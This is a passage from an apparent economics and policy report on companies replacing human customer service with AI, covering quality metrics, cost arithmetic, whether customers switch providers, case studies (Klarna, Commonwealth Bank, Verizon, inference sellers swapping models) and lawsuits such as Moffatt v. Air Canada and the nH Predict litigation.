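T-Tech's customers did not seem to notice the better answers. The share of conversations with mistakes fell by almost two thirds, but the average rating was 4.38 for the new agent and 4.45 for the old bot, a difference that could be chance. At Alibaba, customers gave much lower ratings to chats the AI handled alone, although they came back no more often. Ratings seem to reflect how a conversation felt more than whether the answer was right, as one would expect of a credence good, whose quality customers cannot easily judge even after receiving it.

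| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Does it show up in the deployer's costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat length | Time the customer and the staff spend | Whether the answer was right | Yes, as staff time |
| Share closed without staff | Work the AI takes from people | Customers who gave up | Yes, it is most of the saving |
| Repeat contact | Problems that come back | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer | Partly, as extra contacts |
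| Rating | How the customers who respond felt | Mistakes they can't spot | No |
| Expert review | Wrong answers, including ones customers believed | Lost time and annoyance | No, and the review costs money |

In Alibaba's trial, a chat that the AI finished alone took about half the usual time and required no typing from a worker. A deployer that watches only its costs would see both changes as good news. The 0.858-point drop appears only in customer ratings, and just 17% of customers left one.

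The share of cases closed without staff is, by itself, weak evidence that problems were solved. It counts a customer who gives up and closes the window the same as one who got a refund, so Stoianov and colleagues track repeat contact separately. The distinction matters to anyone who pays an AI supplier for each resolved case. Satisfaction scores can mislead too. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people. An AI may therefore be rated highly because it was given the easy questions.

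A repeat contact costs the company money, but less when AI handles it. Suppose a bad answer at the helpdesk with a million contacts a year brings the customer back once. The company pays $6 for that mistake if a person handles the second contact, and $1 if the AI does. The customer loses as much time as before, but a smaller share of the loss returns to the company, so it has much less reason to get the answer right the first time.

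Companies also count repeat contacts over different periods. Alibaba used seven days in one experiment and three in the other, while T-Tech's main figure covered 48 hours. All of these would miss a customer who gets back in touch after learning three weeks later that a refund never arrived. The repeat-contact rate is useful for comparing two systems in the same company, but not for comparing companies.

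### Pricing the saving and the loss

The average Alibaba chat took up 248 seconds of a worker's attention. If workers cost $10 an hour (an invented figure), a chat that the AI finishes alone would save about $0.69, before the cost of the AI and the supervision. During the trial, though, Alibaba paid workers for a standard chat whether or not the AI handled it, so it would save on wages only once it needed fewer workers.

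The customer also gains, because the chat ends about 220 seconds sooner, which is worth $0.61 at $10 an hour. But the customer rates the service 0.858 points lower, and nobody knows what that is worth in dollars. If customers would pay less than $1.30 a chat to avoid whatever they disliked, the switch is still worthwhile overall. If they would pay $3, they lose $2.39 a chat after subtracting the value of the time they gain. That is more than three times Alibaba's saving, yet Alibaba would still profit unless its returned share were above 0.29.

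A deployer could find out, for instance by offering a small discount to customers who agree to use the AI and seeing how many accept. It has little reason to run that test if most of the loss falls on customers. As Klarna's mixed signals showed, a company can know exactly how much it saves and still argue about whether there is any loss.

Quality is much easier to price when a bad conversation directly costs the deployer money, as in sales chat, where the company loses the sale. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested an AI sales agent against the human chat staff of 20 websites. Among visitors who started a conversation, 11.26% of those who chatted with the AI bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction was 4.42 for the AI and 4.43 for the staff, and a conversation cost $0.06 with the AI and $3.40 with a person.

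Tannenbaum founded the company that sells the agent, and many of the websites came through his own business contacts. The paper's plan counts the AI as equal to people if it falls no more than 10% behind them, but its results use a limit of 7%. Visitors were more likely to start a chat with the AI than with a person, so the two groups may not be alike. Even so, a website owner could repeat the test and see the result in its own sales.

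A lender that uses AI to chase late payments has an equally clear measure, which is how much borrowers repay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI callers with human ones and found that the AI was substantially less effective at getting borrowers to pay. Bringing in people after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

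As with Alibaba's frustrated customers, a person who took over could not fully undo the effect of the AI's first attempt. But here the lender bears the loss itself. On a late payment of $500, 1% is $5, which the lender can compare with the cost of having a person make the first calls.

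## Whether customers notice and leave

The lender that used AI callers could see the missing repayments in its own accounts. Most deployers, however, feel a loss of quality only when customers leave. To leave, a customer has to notice the problem, blame the company for it, have somewhere better to go and then switch.

At the helpdesk with a million contacts a year, AI caused 100,000 extra failures and 10,000 customers left. That would happen if, for example, half of the affected customers noticed the failure (50,000), 60% of those blamed the company rather than themselves or bad luck (30,000), two thirds of those could switch without paying a penalty (20,000), and half of those did (10,000). Their leaving costs the company $1 million a year in profit, an eighth of what customers lost.

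Because the rates multiply, one low rate keeps the number of departures low even if the others are high. If customers have no other provider, nobody leaves, and the returned share falls from 0.2 to 0.075, which comes from refunds and penalties alone. If every customer noticed the failure and the other rates held, 20,000 would leave and the share would reach 0.325. The deployer would then keep human agents on the hard contacts, where the threshold is 0.31. If it couldn't sort the contacts, it would still profit from automating all of them. Lost business would prevent that only if 44,000 of the 100,000 customers left.

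These calculations assume that only one company has switched. If every provider in the market switches and has the same failure rate, each loses 10,000 customers and picks up about 10,000 from the others. Customers go to the trouble of moving, the providers' profits hardly change, and no provider has a reason to switch back.

### Where the steps break down

Insurance customers have trouble noticing poor claims handling. A household may go ten years without making a claim, and until then it can't tell good handling from bad. If an AI system then wrongly rejects its claim, the household gets a letter citing an exclusion in the policy, and few people can tell whether the exclusion applies. Those who do work it out may find that other insurers charge them more because of the recent claim.

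Bank customers notice more, since a missing transfer is hard to overlook, but switching banks is a lot of work. Their salary, rent and a dozen regular payments all run through the account, and the mortgage may be at the same bank. Long contracts also discourage customers from leaving. A customer who loses $80 to a bad answer in month three won't pay a $150 exit fee to leave, and when the contract ends in month 24, the bad answer no longer bothers them much.

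Some customers didn't choose the provider. An employee whose firm has outsourced its computer support can't take a broken laptop to a rival helpdesk. The firm can change supplier, but the person who signs the contract sees a monthly report of response times and closed cases, which may look excellent even when employees are getting poor help. Hospital patients and people claiming benefits often can't choose their provider either.

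The hardest step to predict is whom customers will blame. They may attribute a wrong answer to the company's rules, or to the person who took over from the AI and had to give them the bad news. Dissatisfaction alone also doesn't make customers leave. Alibaba's customers gave much lower ratings to chats that AI finished by itself, but switching to another company takes far longer than leaving a low rating.

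### A laboratory test of reputation

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, customers who can't judge quality are protected if they can verify what they received or if sellers are liable for inadequate work. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a small laboratory market with 936 students, who earned about €14 each. They also tested whether reputation or competition could protect customers.

Four sellers and four customers traded over 16 rounds. In each round a customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could see which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. A thorough repair cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 points to the customer and an unfixed one nothing. The seller posted a price for each repair, and the customer could accept or walk away. If the customer walked away, each got 1.6 points.

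A seller who did a cheap repair on a serious problem saved 4 points and cost the customer 10, so the choice resembles the wasteful kind of AI replacement. In theory, this market should collapse if sellers are free to cheat. Each side gets 1.6 points by not trading. A customer who expects a cheap repair every time gets 10 points half the time, or 5 on average, and so will pay at most 3, since prices were whole numbers. At that price the seller makes 1 point, which is less than the seller would get by not trading.

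The researchers then switched four conditions on and off in all 16 combinations. Under liability, the seller had to fix the problem. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the repair it had actually done. Reputation let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them compare four sellers' prices and choose. The table gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved together.

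| Rules on sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability raised efficiency from 18% to 84%. No combination without liability got as far as half.

With reputation alone, the share of customers who traded rose from 45% to 63%, but sellers were no more trustworthy. They left 56% of serious problems unfixed, compared with 53% before. Sellers earned more, and customers did no better. Competition lowered prices and raised the share of customers who traded to 73%, but sellers still cheated. In all four markets without rules, customers would have been better off not trading.

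Customers did react to bad service. In the anonymous markets without liability, 57% of customers who had just had an adequate repair traded again in the next round, compared with 32% of those whose serious problem had gone unfixed. But a cheap repair always fixes a minor problem, so a seller who provided only cheap repairs disappointed customers only half the time. The other customers were satisfied and learned nothing about the seller.

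It is more surprising that verifiability failed. In theory it works if sellers set prices that earn them the same on either repair, which here meant a price difference of 4 points. Sellers did this in about 4% of cases. They most often charged 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the thorough one, which earned them 4 points and 2 points respectively. Customers knew which repair they had bought, but not whether it was the one they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's tip about asking the mechanic for the old part was therefore not much use, as the later paper acknowledges. Likewise, a broadband company that charges $40 whether a person or AI answers its helpdesk earns more when AI does, even if it tells households they are talking to AI.

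The experiment may understate how well reputation works. Customers knew only their own history with a seller and had no reviews to read, and everyone knew that the market would close after round 16. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always found out when a seller had cheated them and reputation had large effects. On that evidence, reputation should work better against long queues than against wrong answers about a fee. The experiment also made liability more effective than it would be in practice, because the software prevented sellers from leaving a serious problem unfixed, which no court can do. About a quarter of sellers did the right repair every time even with no rules.

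### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

People usually cite Klarna as proof that the market corrects a bad switch to AI. The story normally begins with the company's bold claims for its assistant in early 2024 and ends in May 2025, when its chief executive admitted to "lower quality" and the company began hiring people again.

That November, CXM (2025) reported Klarna's latest figures, which showed the assistant doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and saving about $60 million. The work done by Klarna's AI had therefore grown by about a fifth while the company was supposedly retreating from AI. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna also said that satisfaction with the assistant was "on-par" with a human agent, while an industry analyst called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". The analyst thought customers were right to complain about the assistant's generic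 answers and its inability to deal with anything complicated.

By early 2026 the figure was still more than 850 agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes the remaining human agents as a service for VIPs. Klarna has been recruiting some of them from its own customers, who already know the product and can log in when demand rises.

There is little sign that customers left during these events. Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million customers in the second quarter of 2026, and 27% more revenue than a year earlier. In the third quarter, purchases through Klarna grew by 24% in the US and 7% elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026).

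But growth on this scale is weak evidence about the helpdesk either way. People choose Klarna at the checkout because of its payment terms, and most rarely contact it. The assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, which implies about 41 million chats a year in all. If one chat in 200 drove a customer away for good, Klarna would lose about 200,000 customers a year, or 0.17% of those it has now. Nobody outside the company could detect that loss in its results, and the company itself might struggle to.

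So Klarna did correct course, but only partly, and probably not because customers left. It had boasted about its AI more loudly than almost any other company and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for bad service could hurt it in ways it wouldn't hurt a regional broadband provider. The result resembles the better arrangement at the million-contact helpdesk, with AI handling the simple contacts and people handling the hard ones. But the change took more than a year, and customers whose cases went badly in the meantime had already borne the loss.

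The talk of VIPs is also a reason for caution, because Klarna sells paid memberships. If access to a person becomes a membership benefit, the correction will mainly reach the customers who pay for it. Klarna would then offer two grades of service, as in Mussa and Rosen's model.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision much faster, and for a different reason. In June 2025 it introduced an AI voice bot. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month the bank announced that 45 customer-service jobs were redundant because, it said, the bot had reduced the number of calls.

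Staff told their union the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised to the 45 workers and let them keep their jobs. It told HRD, for the article *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

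Customers only had to keep calling, not leave, for this to happen, because a bank with too few people to answer the phone finds out within weeks and pays for it in overtime. In this report's terms, the bank had overestimated its saving, and neither side's account includes a measure of lost quality. If the bot had cut the number of calls by giving people wrong answers that they believed, the bank's forecast would have come true and the 45 jobs would have gone.

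The reversal didn't slow the bank's job cuts for long. In early 2026 the bank moved to cut about 300 roles, many in technology (The Australia Today, *Major Aussie bank cuts 300 jobs after $5bn profit*). About 120 more cuts followed, 43 of them at its subsidiary Bankwest, although Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, attributes only six of the Bankwest cuts directly to automation.

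### Verizon's live chat

Executives and some customers of Verizon, the American phone company, describe its service very differently. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dan Schulman, told Bloomberg TV that Verizon had spent three months trying out AI agents that were replacing some of its staff. He said their satisfaction rate was 12.8 percentage points better than "what we had before", according to Willing (2026), in *Verizon CEO*. He didn't say whether the earlier service used people or an older chatbot, or how the company had chosen which customers got the new agents.

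The case against comes mostly from Reddit. Omar Sohail's *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* describes a customer whose home service was terrible. She was told in a support chat that her old address was the cause. When she pointed out that this couldn't explain a neighbour's identical problem, the reply called it an "excellent catch". She plausibly concluded from the style that she was talking to something like ChatGPT, but a person pasting in AI suggestions would have sounded the same, and the article relies on a single thread.

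Another customer went through all four steps. PhoneArena reports that Verizon wrongly billed a traveller about $500 for equipment already returned, then disconnected the traveller for not paying. Without a working phone, the customer could reach the company only by chat, which didn't solve the problem, and the customer left. Even here it's unclear how much AI was to blame, since the billing error came first and a human agent might have been just as stuck.

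Verizon's results show no sign that stories like this are common enough to matter to it. The company gained a net 406,000 contract phone customers in the third quarter of 2026, its best third quarter in five years (Verizon, 2026). The share leaving each month fell 0.04 percentage points to 0.94%. The company credits simpler pricing and its loyalty programme.

At that monthly rate, Verizon loses about 11% of these customers a year, while the big AI providers lose more than half of theirs. Lost business is hard to trace. A phone company with 10 million customers and Verizon's rate loses 94,000 of them in an ordinary month. If bad AI chats drove out another 1,000, the rate would rise by 0.01 points, a quarter of the change that Verizon attributed to pricing and loyalty offers. To find out whether AI was driving customers away, a manager would have to randomly assign some customers to AI and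 others to a person, then count the departures from each group over the next year or two.

### Surveys and complaint counts

Without such tests, both sides rely on surveys, most of which come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Consumer Cellular, a phone company that competes with Verizon for customers, warned in its press release *Consumer Alert* (2026) that AI customer service may be driving customers away. Surveys published by suppliers of AI agents tend to show high customer satisfaction.

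Verizon's *AI and the Empathy Gap*, a survey of 5,000 consumers in seven countries, found that 88% were satisfied with service mostly or wholly from people and only 60% with service driven by AI. This finding deserves some extra weight because it goes against the commercial interest of Verizon, which sells customer-service technology to other businesses. The finding and Schulman's 12.8 points can both be true, because the survey covers every company's AI, including years of bad chatbots, while his figure covers one new system at one company.

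Even a neutral survey measures opinions, which customers can hold without acting on them. Gartner (2026) reports that 87% of customers think companies using generative AI for service must provide access to a human agent. This doesn't show that 87% would leave a company that didn't, since most of them have probably stayed with several companies that make reaching an agent very difficult.

Complaint counts depend on how easy it is to complain, even though they look more reliable because each complaint takes some effort. For example, a company might have 10,000 service failures a year and receive complaints from 2% of the customers affected, or 200 complaints. It then switches to AI, failures rise to 15,000, and the complaint form moves to the end of a long chat that half of the would-be complainers abandon. Complaints fall to 150. The company could truthfully report 25% fewer complaints even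 though failures rose by 50%.

Complaint counts can also overstate a decline in service. Anyone can now ask an AI model to write a firm, well-organised complaint in a minute, so counts may rise at companies whose service hasn't changed. A useful measure would be the deployer's complaints per contact, including complaints to outside bodies, compared with the rate over the same months at rivals that kept their staff.

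### When the seller swaps the AI model

Many businesses pay per request to use an AI model that another company runs on its own computers. They can easily switch sellers, which may take a few lines of code, but they have trouble noticing when quality drops. The seller can save money by quietly running a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the advertised one that stores its numbers less precisely. The buyer pays the same price and gets answers that look much the same.

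In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a way to check whether sellers were serving the genuine model. Anyone could download Meta's Llama models, so the researchers ran the originals themselves and compared their answers with those from commercial sellers given the same prompts. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as alike as answers from the same set. With about ten answers to each prompt, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's originals. That doesn't prove that the 11 sellers were cheating, since a software error or a different setting can also change the answers, but their customers weren't getting the model as Meta released it.

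Later work has made detecting a swapped model look harder. In 2025 Will Cai and colleagues tried the available tests against sellers who might evade them, and found that tests using only the text of the answers were weak against subtle changes. A seller can swap the model for only some requests, or recognise a well-known test question and send it to the advertised model. Checking the probabilities the model gave each word works better, but many sellers don't reveal them. Another option is special hardware that certifies which model is running.

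Swapping in a cheaper model is much harder to detect when the seller does it for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of a buyer's questions correctly and the cheaper one 70%. If the seller swaps every request, accuracy falls by 10 points, and the buyer needs about 64 test questions to show that a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. If the seller swaps one request in ten, it saves a tenth as much, but accuracy falls by only 1 point and the buyer needs about 6,400 questions.

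These buyers are unusually well placed to notice a loss of quality, because they have engineers and an original to compare with. When the model isn't open, they can compare a reseller's version with the developer's own service, but nobody outside the developer can check that service. Developers sometimes check other companies' versions of their models, since a bad copy harms the developer's reputation. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI began publishing comparisons of its own Kimi K2 service with the versions other companies sell.

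Clients of professional firms face a similar problem. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers radiologists, auditors and translators whose AI writes as well as an expert. A polished report used to be some evidence that a firm was skilled, but now any firm can produce one by buying a good AI model. Firms still differ in how often their staff catch the AI's mistakes, a skill that fades without practice. Clients never see this difference, so a firm that has let its experts go can keep sending out equally polished reports until something goes badly wrong.

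Bauer's answer is for firms to promise to pay clients if a mistake gets through, which costs a careful firm less than a careless one. In an invented example, the AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs. The careful firm's staff catch 80% of these mistakes, the careless firm's staff catch 20%, and clients can prove half of those that get through. A promise to pay $1,000 for each proven mistake costs the careful firm an average of $10 a job and the careless firm $40. If clients will pay $25 extra for a job that comes with the promise, only the careful firm gains by making it, so clients can tell the two apart without judging the reports.

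This depends on clients being able to prove the mistake. If they could prove only one mistake in twenty, the promise would cost the careful firm $1 a job and the careless firm $4, and both would make it for $25.

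## Court and regulatory cases

Customers who can't leave can still sue, and regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In the best-known cases about AI services, though, the company had said something untrue or broken a promise. Customers have much weaker grounds to sue when a company describes its service honestly and the service gets worse.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. According to its chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's date. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, under which passengers could not apply after travelling.

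Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640, applied for a refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

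Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. By the tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88, so addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. For this one passenger, the airline paid the whole loss plus about a quarter more. But if the chatbot had given the same answer to 100 passengers who lost the same amount, and only Moffatt had claimed, the returned share α would have been about 0.012.

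Moffatt was also an unusually good claimant, who had a screenshot of the chat and pursued the claim for over a year. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared airline might have won. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

A human agent might not have prevented the loss. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate reduced fare, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications.

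### False claims about AI

DoNotPay sold an online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the company with deceptive business practices in September 2024. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

The FTC (2025) unanimously approved the final order, which requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim. The FTC's case summary describes the ban as covering claims to replace any professional service. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't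 deliver on promises*.

The FTC's case rested on DoNotPay's lack of evidence for its claims, so the agency didn't need to show that the company's documents were worse than a lawyer's. DoNotPay could still sell the same software as a cheap way to fill in forms. The FTC's announcement doesn't estimate subscribers' losses. If they lost $2 million, the company's payment returned slightly less than a tenth of that.

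The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, has acted against firms that made the opposite claim, advertising AI they didn't have. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had falsely claimed for four years to use AI and its clients' data to pick investments, and that Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, also without admitting or denying the findings.

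The law firm Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) cites sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act, which prohibit deceptive conduct by advisers, as the legal basis for the actions. A separate marketing rule bans untrue statements in advisers' advertisements.

A fund manager would break the same rules if it replaced its analysts with AI and kept advertising a team of forty researchers. But a single penalty of $225,000 would be small next to the $10 million a year that investors lose in the earlier example of a $10 billion fund. It would add about 0.02 to α in the year the manager paid it, or about 0.002 averaged over ten years. It also would not compensate investors, because civil penalties normally go to the government.

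### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other patients or their families sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth. They allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of physicians to decide when to stop paying.

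nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate. Staff who missed it risked discipline. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry. UnitedHealth's position is that the tool supports care planning and physicians decide coverage, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The company denies liability in UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

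In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had written in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care, without mentioning AI. To decide the two claims, the court need only compare UnitedHealth's conduct with those documents.

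Tunheim dismissed the other five claims, including claims that the denials themselves were unreasonable, because federal Medicare rules on how insurers decide coverage override state law on the same subject. He didn't find that the denials were reasonable. If UnitedHealth had written that software might help decide coverage, the two surviving claims would have had little basis.

In the lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce documents on how it designed nH Predict, how its AI review board supervised the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. Elkins cited a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled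 after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A higher denial rate doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, but the documents could at least reveal the saving S, which deployers rarely publish in detail.

The case has produced no compensation after three years. The plaintiffs want damages partly for the extra premium they say members paid for human review they didn't get (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). On that theory, even members who were never refused a claim lost money. If a million members had each overpaid by $3 a month, they would have lost $36 million a year.

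UnitedHealth has invoked the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that second-guess a price approved by a regulator. Elkins let the company add this defence in September 2026, as the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records, and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat them as a class and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

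Potter notes similar lawsuits against Humana, which used the same tool, and Cigna, whose PxDx system allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. Judge Dale Drozd's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the Cigna plaintiffs to ask for class status.

### When a company is honest about a worse service

A deployer can avoid most of these cases by being careful about what it says, without improving the service. An insurer can disclose that it uses software, an investment adviser can describe its methods accurately, and an airline can warn customers that its chatbot makes mistakes. The airline's warning might not be a complete defence, since Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, but it would make reliance on the chatbot harder to justify.

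The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if nobody made a false statement. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is close to comparing S with L, except that a saving the company keeps would probably not count as a benefit to consumers.

The broadband company from the first example might fail this test. Its 100,000 households together lose $1.8 million a year, and the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Households in the middle of a contract can't easily avoid the change, and they get no price cut. But a case against the company would go well beyond what the FTC has usually done. In a well-known unfairness case from the 1980s, the pest-control company Orkin raised annual fees for about 207,000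 customers and collected more than $7 million. Orkin had also broken a written promise to those customers that the fees would not rise.

The law in many countries also implies a duty of care in service contracts. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. Customers can ask for the work to be redone or for a price reduction, and traders can't remove the duty through contract terms. A service can get worse and still meet this minimum standard. For example, if a court would accept wrong answers to 4% of customers from a reasonable helpdesk, a company could replace staff who gave wrong answers to 1% with an AI that gives them to 3% and still meet its duty.

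Professional negligence law is stricter, because doctors, lawyers and accountants must work to the standard of a competent member of their profession, whether or not they use AI. Telling a patient about the AI doesn't excuse a radiology practice that misses an obvious tumour. A hospital that replaces good radiologists with AI therefore faces a risk of negligence claims that the broadband company doesn't.

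Negligence law compares each mistake with what a competent person would have done. This rule can also discourage the use of AI that would help patients, because AI may make fewer mistakes than people do, but of a kind that people would not usually make. Suppose radiologists miss 4 tumours in every 100, and a competent colleague would have caught one of those 4. An AI system misses only 2, but a competent radiologist would have caught both. Using the AI halves the number of patients with a missed tumour but doubles the number with a strong claim.

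### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose an airline handles a million chats a year and AI saves it $5 on each, or $5 million. In 2.5% of chats, the AI gives a wrong answer that costs the customer $300, so customers lose $7.5 million. One in 200 of these customers wins compensation, so the airline pays 125 people $300 each. That totals $37,500, or less than four cents a chat. This adds 0.005 to α, which would have to exceed 0.67 for the airline to keep its staff.

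Customers often have good reason not to claim. In Bauer's model, clients pursue a claim only if they can prove the failure and the payout exceeds the cost of pursuing it. A customer with a claim like Moffatt's, worth C$650, would have to pay C$125 in fees and would get them back only by winning. If the claim takes 20 hours, the customer values their time at C$30 an hour and the chance of winning is 70%, claiming would leave them about C$180 worse off on average.

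In 2023, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to Potter, which makes about 310,000 reversals. If half of the original refusals were wrong, appeals corrected less than a fifth of the wrong ones. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

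The complaint against UnitedHealth gives a far lower appeal rate, about 0.2%, and a success rate of about 90%. The 90% is not the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issues a new refusal after a patient wins, and pays the few who reach the final stages so that their cases never get to a judge. Tunheim had to take these allegations as true at that stage, and excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process before suing.

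An insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it owed from the start, so apart from the cost of handling the appeal, refusing a valid request costs it no more than approving it. In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the usual remedy, which is to award damages equal to the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay. For the airline, whose chance of paying is one in 200, that means $60,000 for each $300 mistake. US courts rarely award anything close to 200 times the harm. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional.

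Small claims can still improve the service. Correcting the chatbot's answer about one fare rule might cost the airline $2,000, which is well worth paying to avoid even part of the $37,500.

But the airline could also reduce the claims against it by making the AI less useful. If the AI answers every refund question by sending the customer to a long page of terms, it makes no false statements, but the customer loses time, which is harder to claim for than lost money.

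### Class actions, arbitration and public enforcement

In a class action, a few customers sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, so it no longer matters that most would never claim on their own. The table compares this with other ways of making the airline pay. The assumed chances are 30% for a class action that settles for a fifth of the loss and 10% for each type of regulatory action. The fine is the total of the two SEC penalties.

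| Route | Expected cost to the airline per year | Added to α |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | $37,500 | 0.005 |
| Individual claims that pay ten times the loss | $375,000 | 0.05 |
| Class action | $450,000 | 0.06 |
| Regulator's fine of $400,000 | $40,000 | 0.005 |
| Regulator's order to refund every customer | $750,000 | 0.10 |

An airline that faced tenfold damages, a class action and both types of regulatory action would still expect to bear only about 22% of the loss. Of these, only the refund order could stop the switch by itself, and its probability would have to rise from 10% to about 67% to do so.

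Winning class status is difficult. In March 2026 another judge in the Minnesota court denied it to patients who said a UnitedHealth subsidiary had failed to fully cover HIV-prevention care. They had no reliable way to identify who had received that care, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). Customers of an AI helpdesk should find it easier to identify who was affected if they can obtain its stored conversations.

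Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, and many also forbid customers to claim as a group, which can block a class action. The Supreme Court enforced such a clause in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), in which a couple had complained about a $30 charge on a phone advertised as free. A clause can also split a group of plaintiffs. UnitedHealth (2026), in its answer to an antitrust suit unrelated to AI, notes that the court sent three of the five named plaintiffs to arbitration and put their claims on hold.

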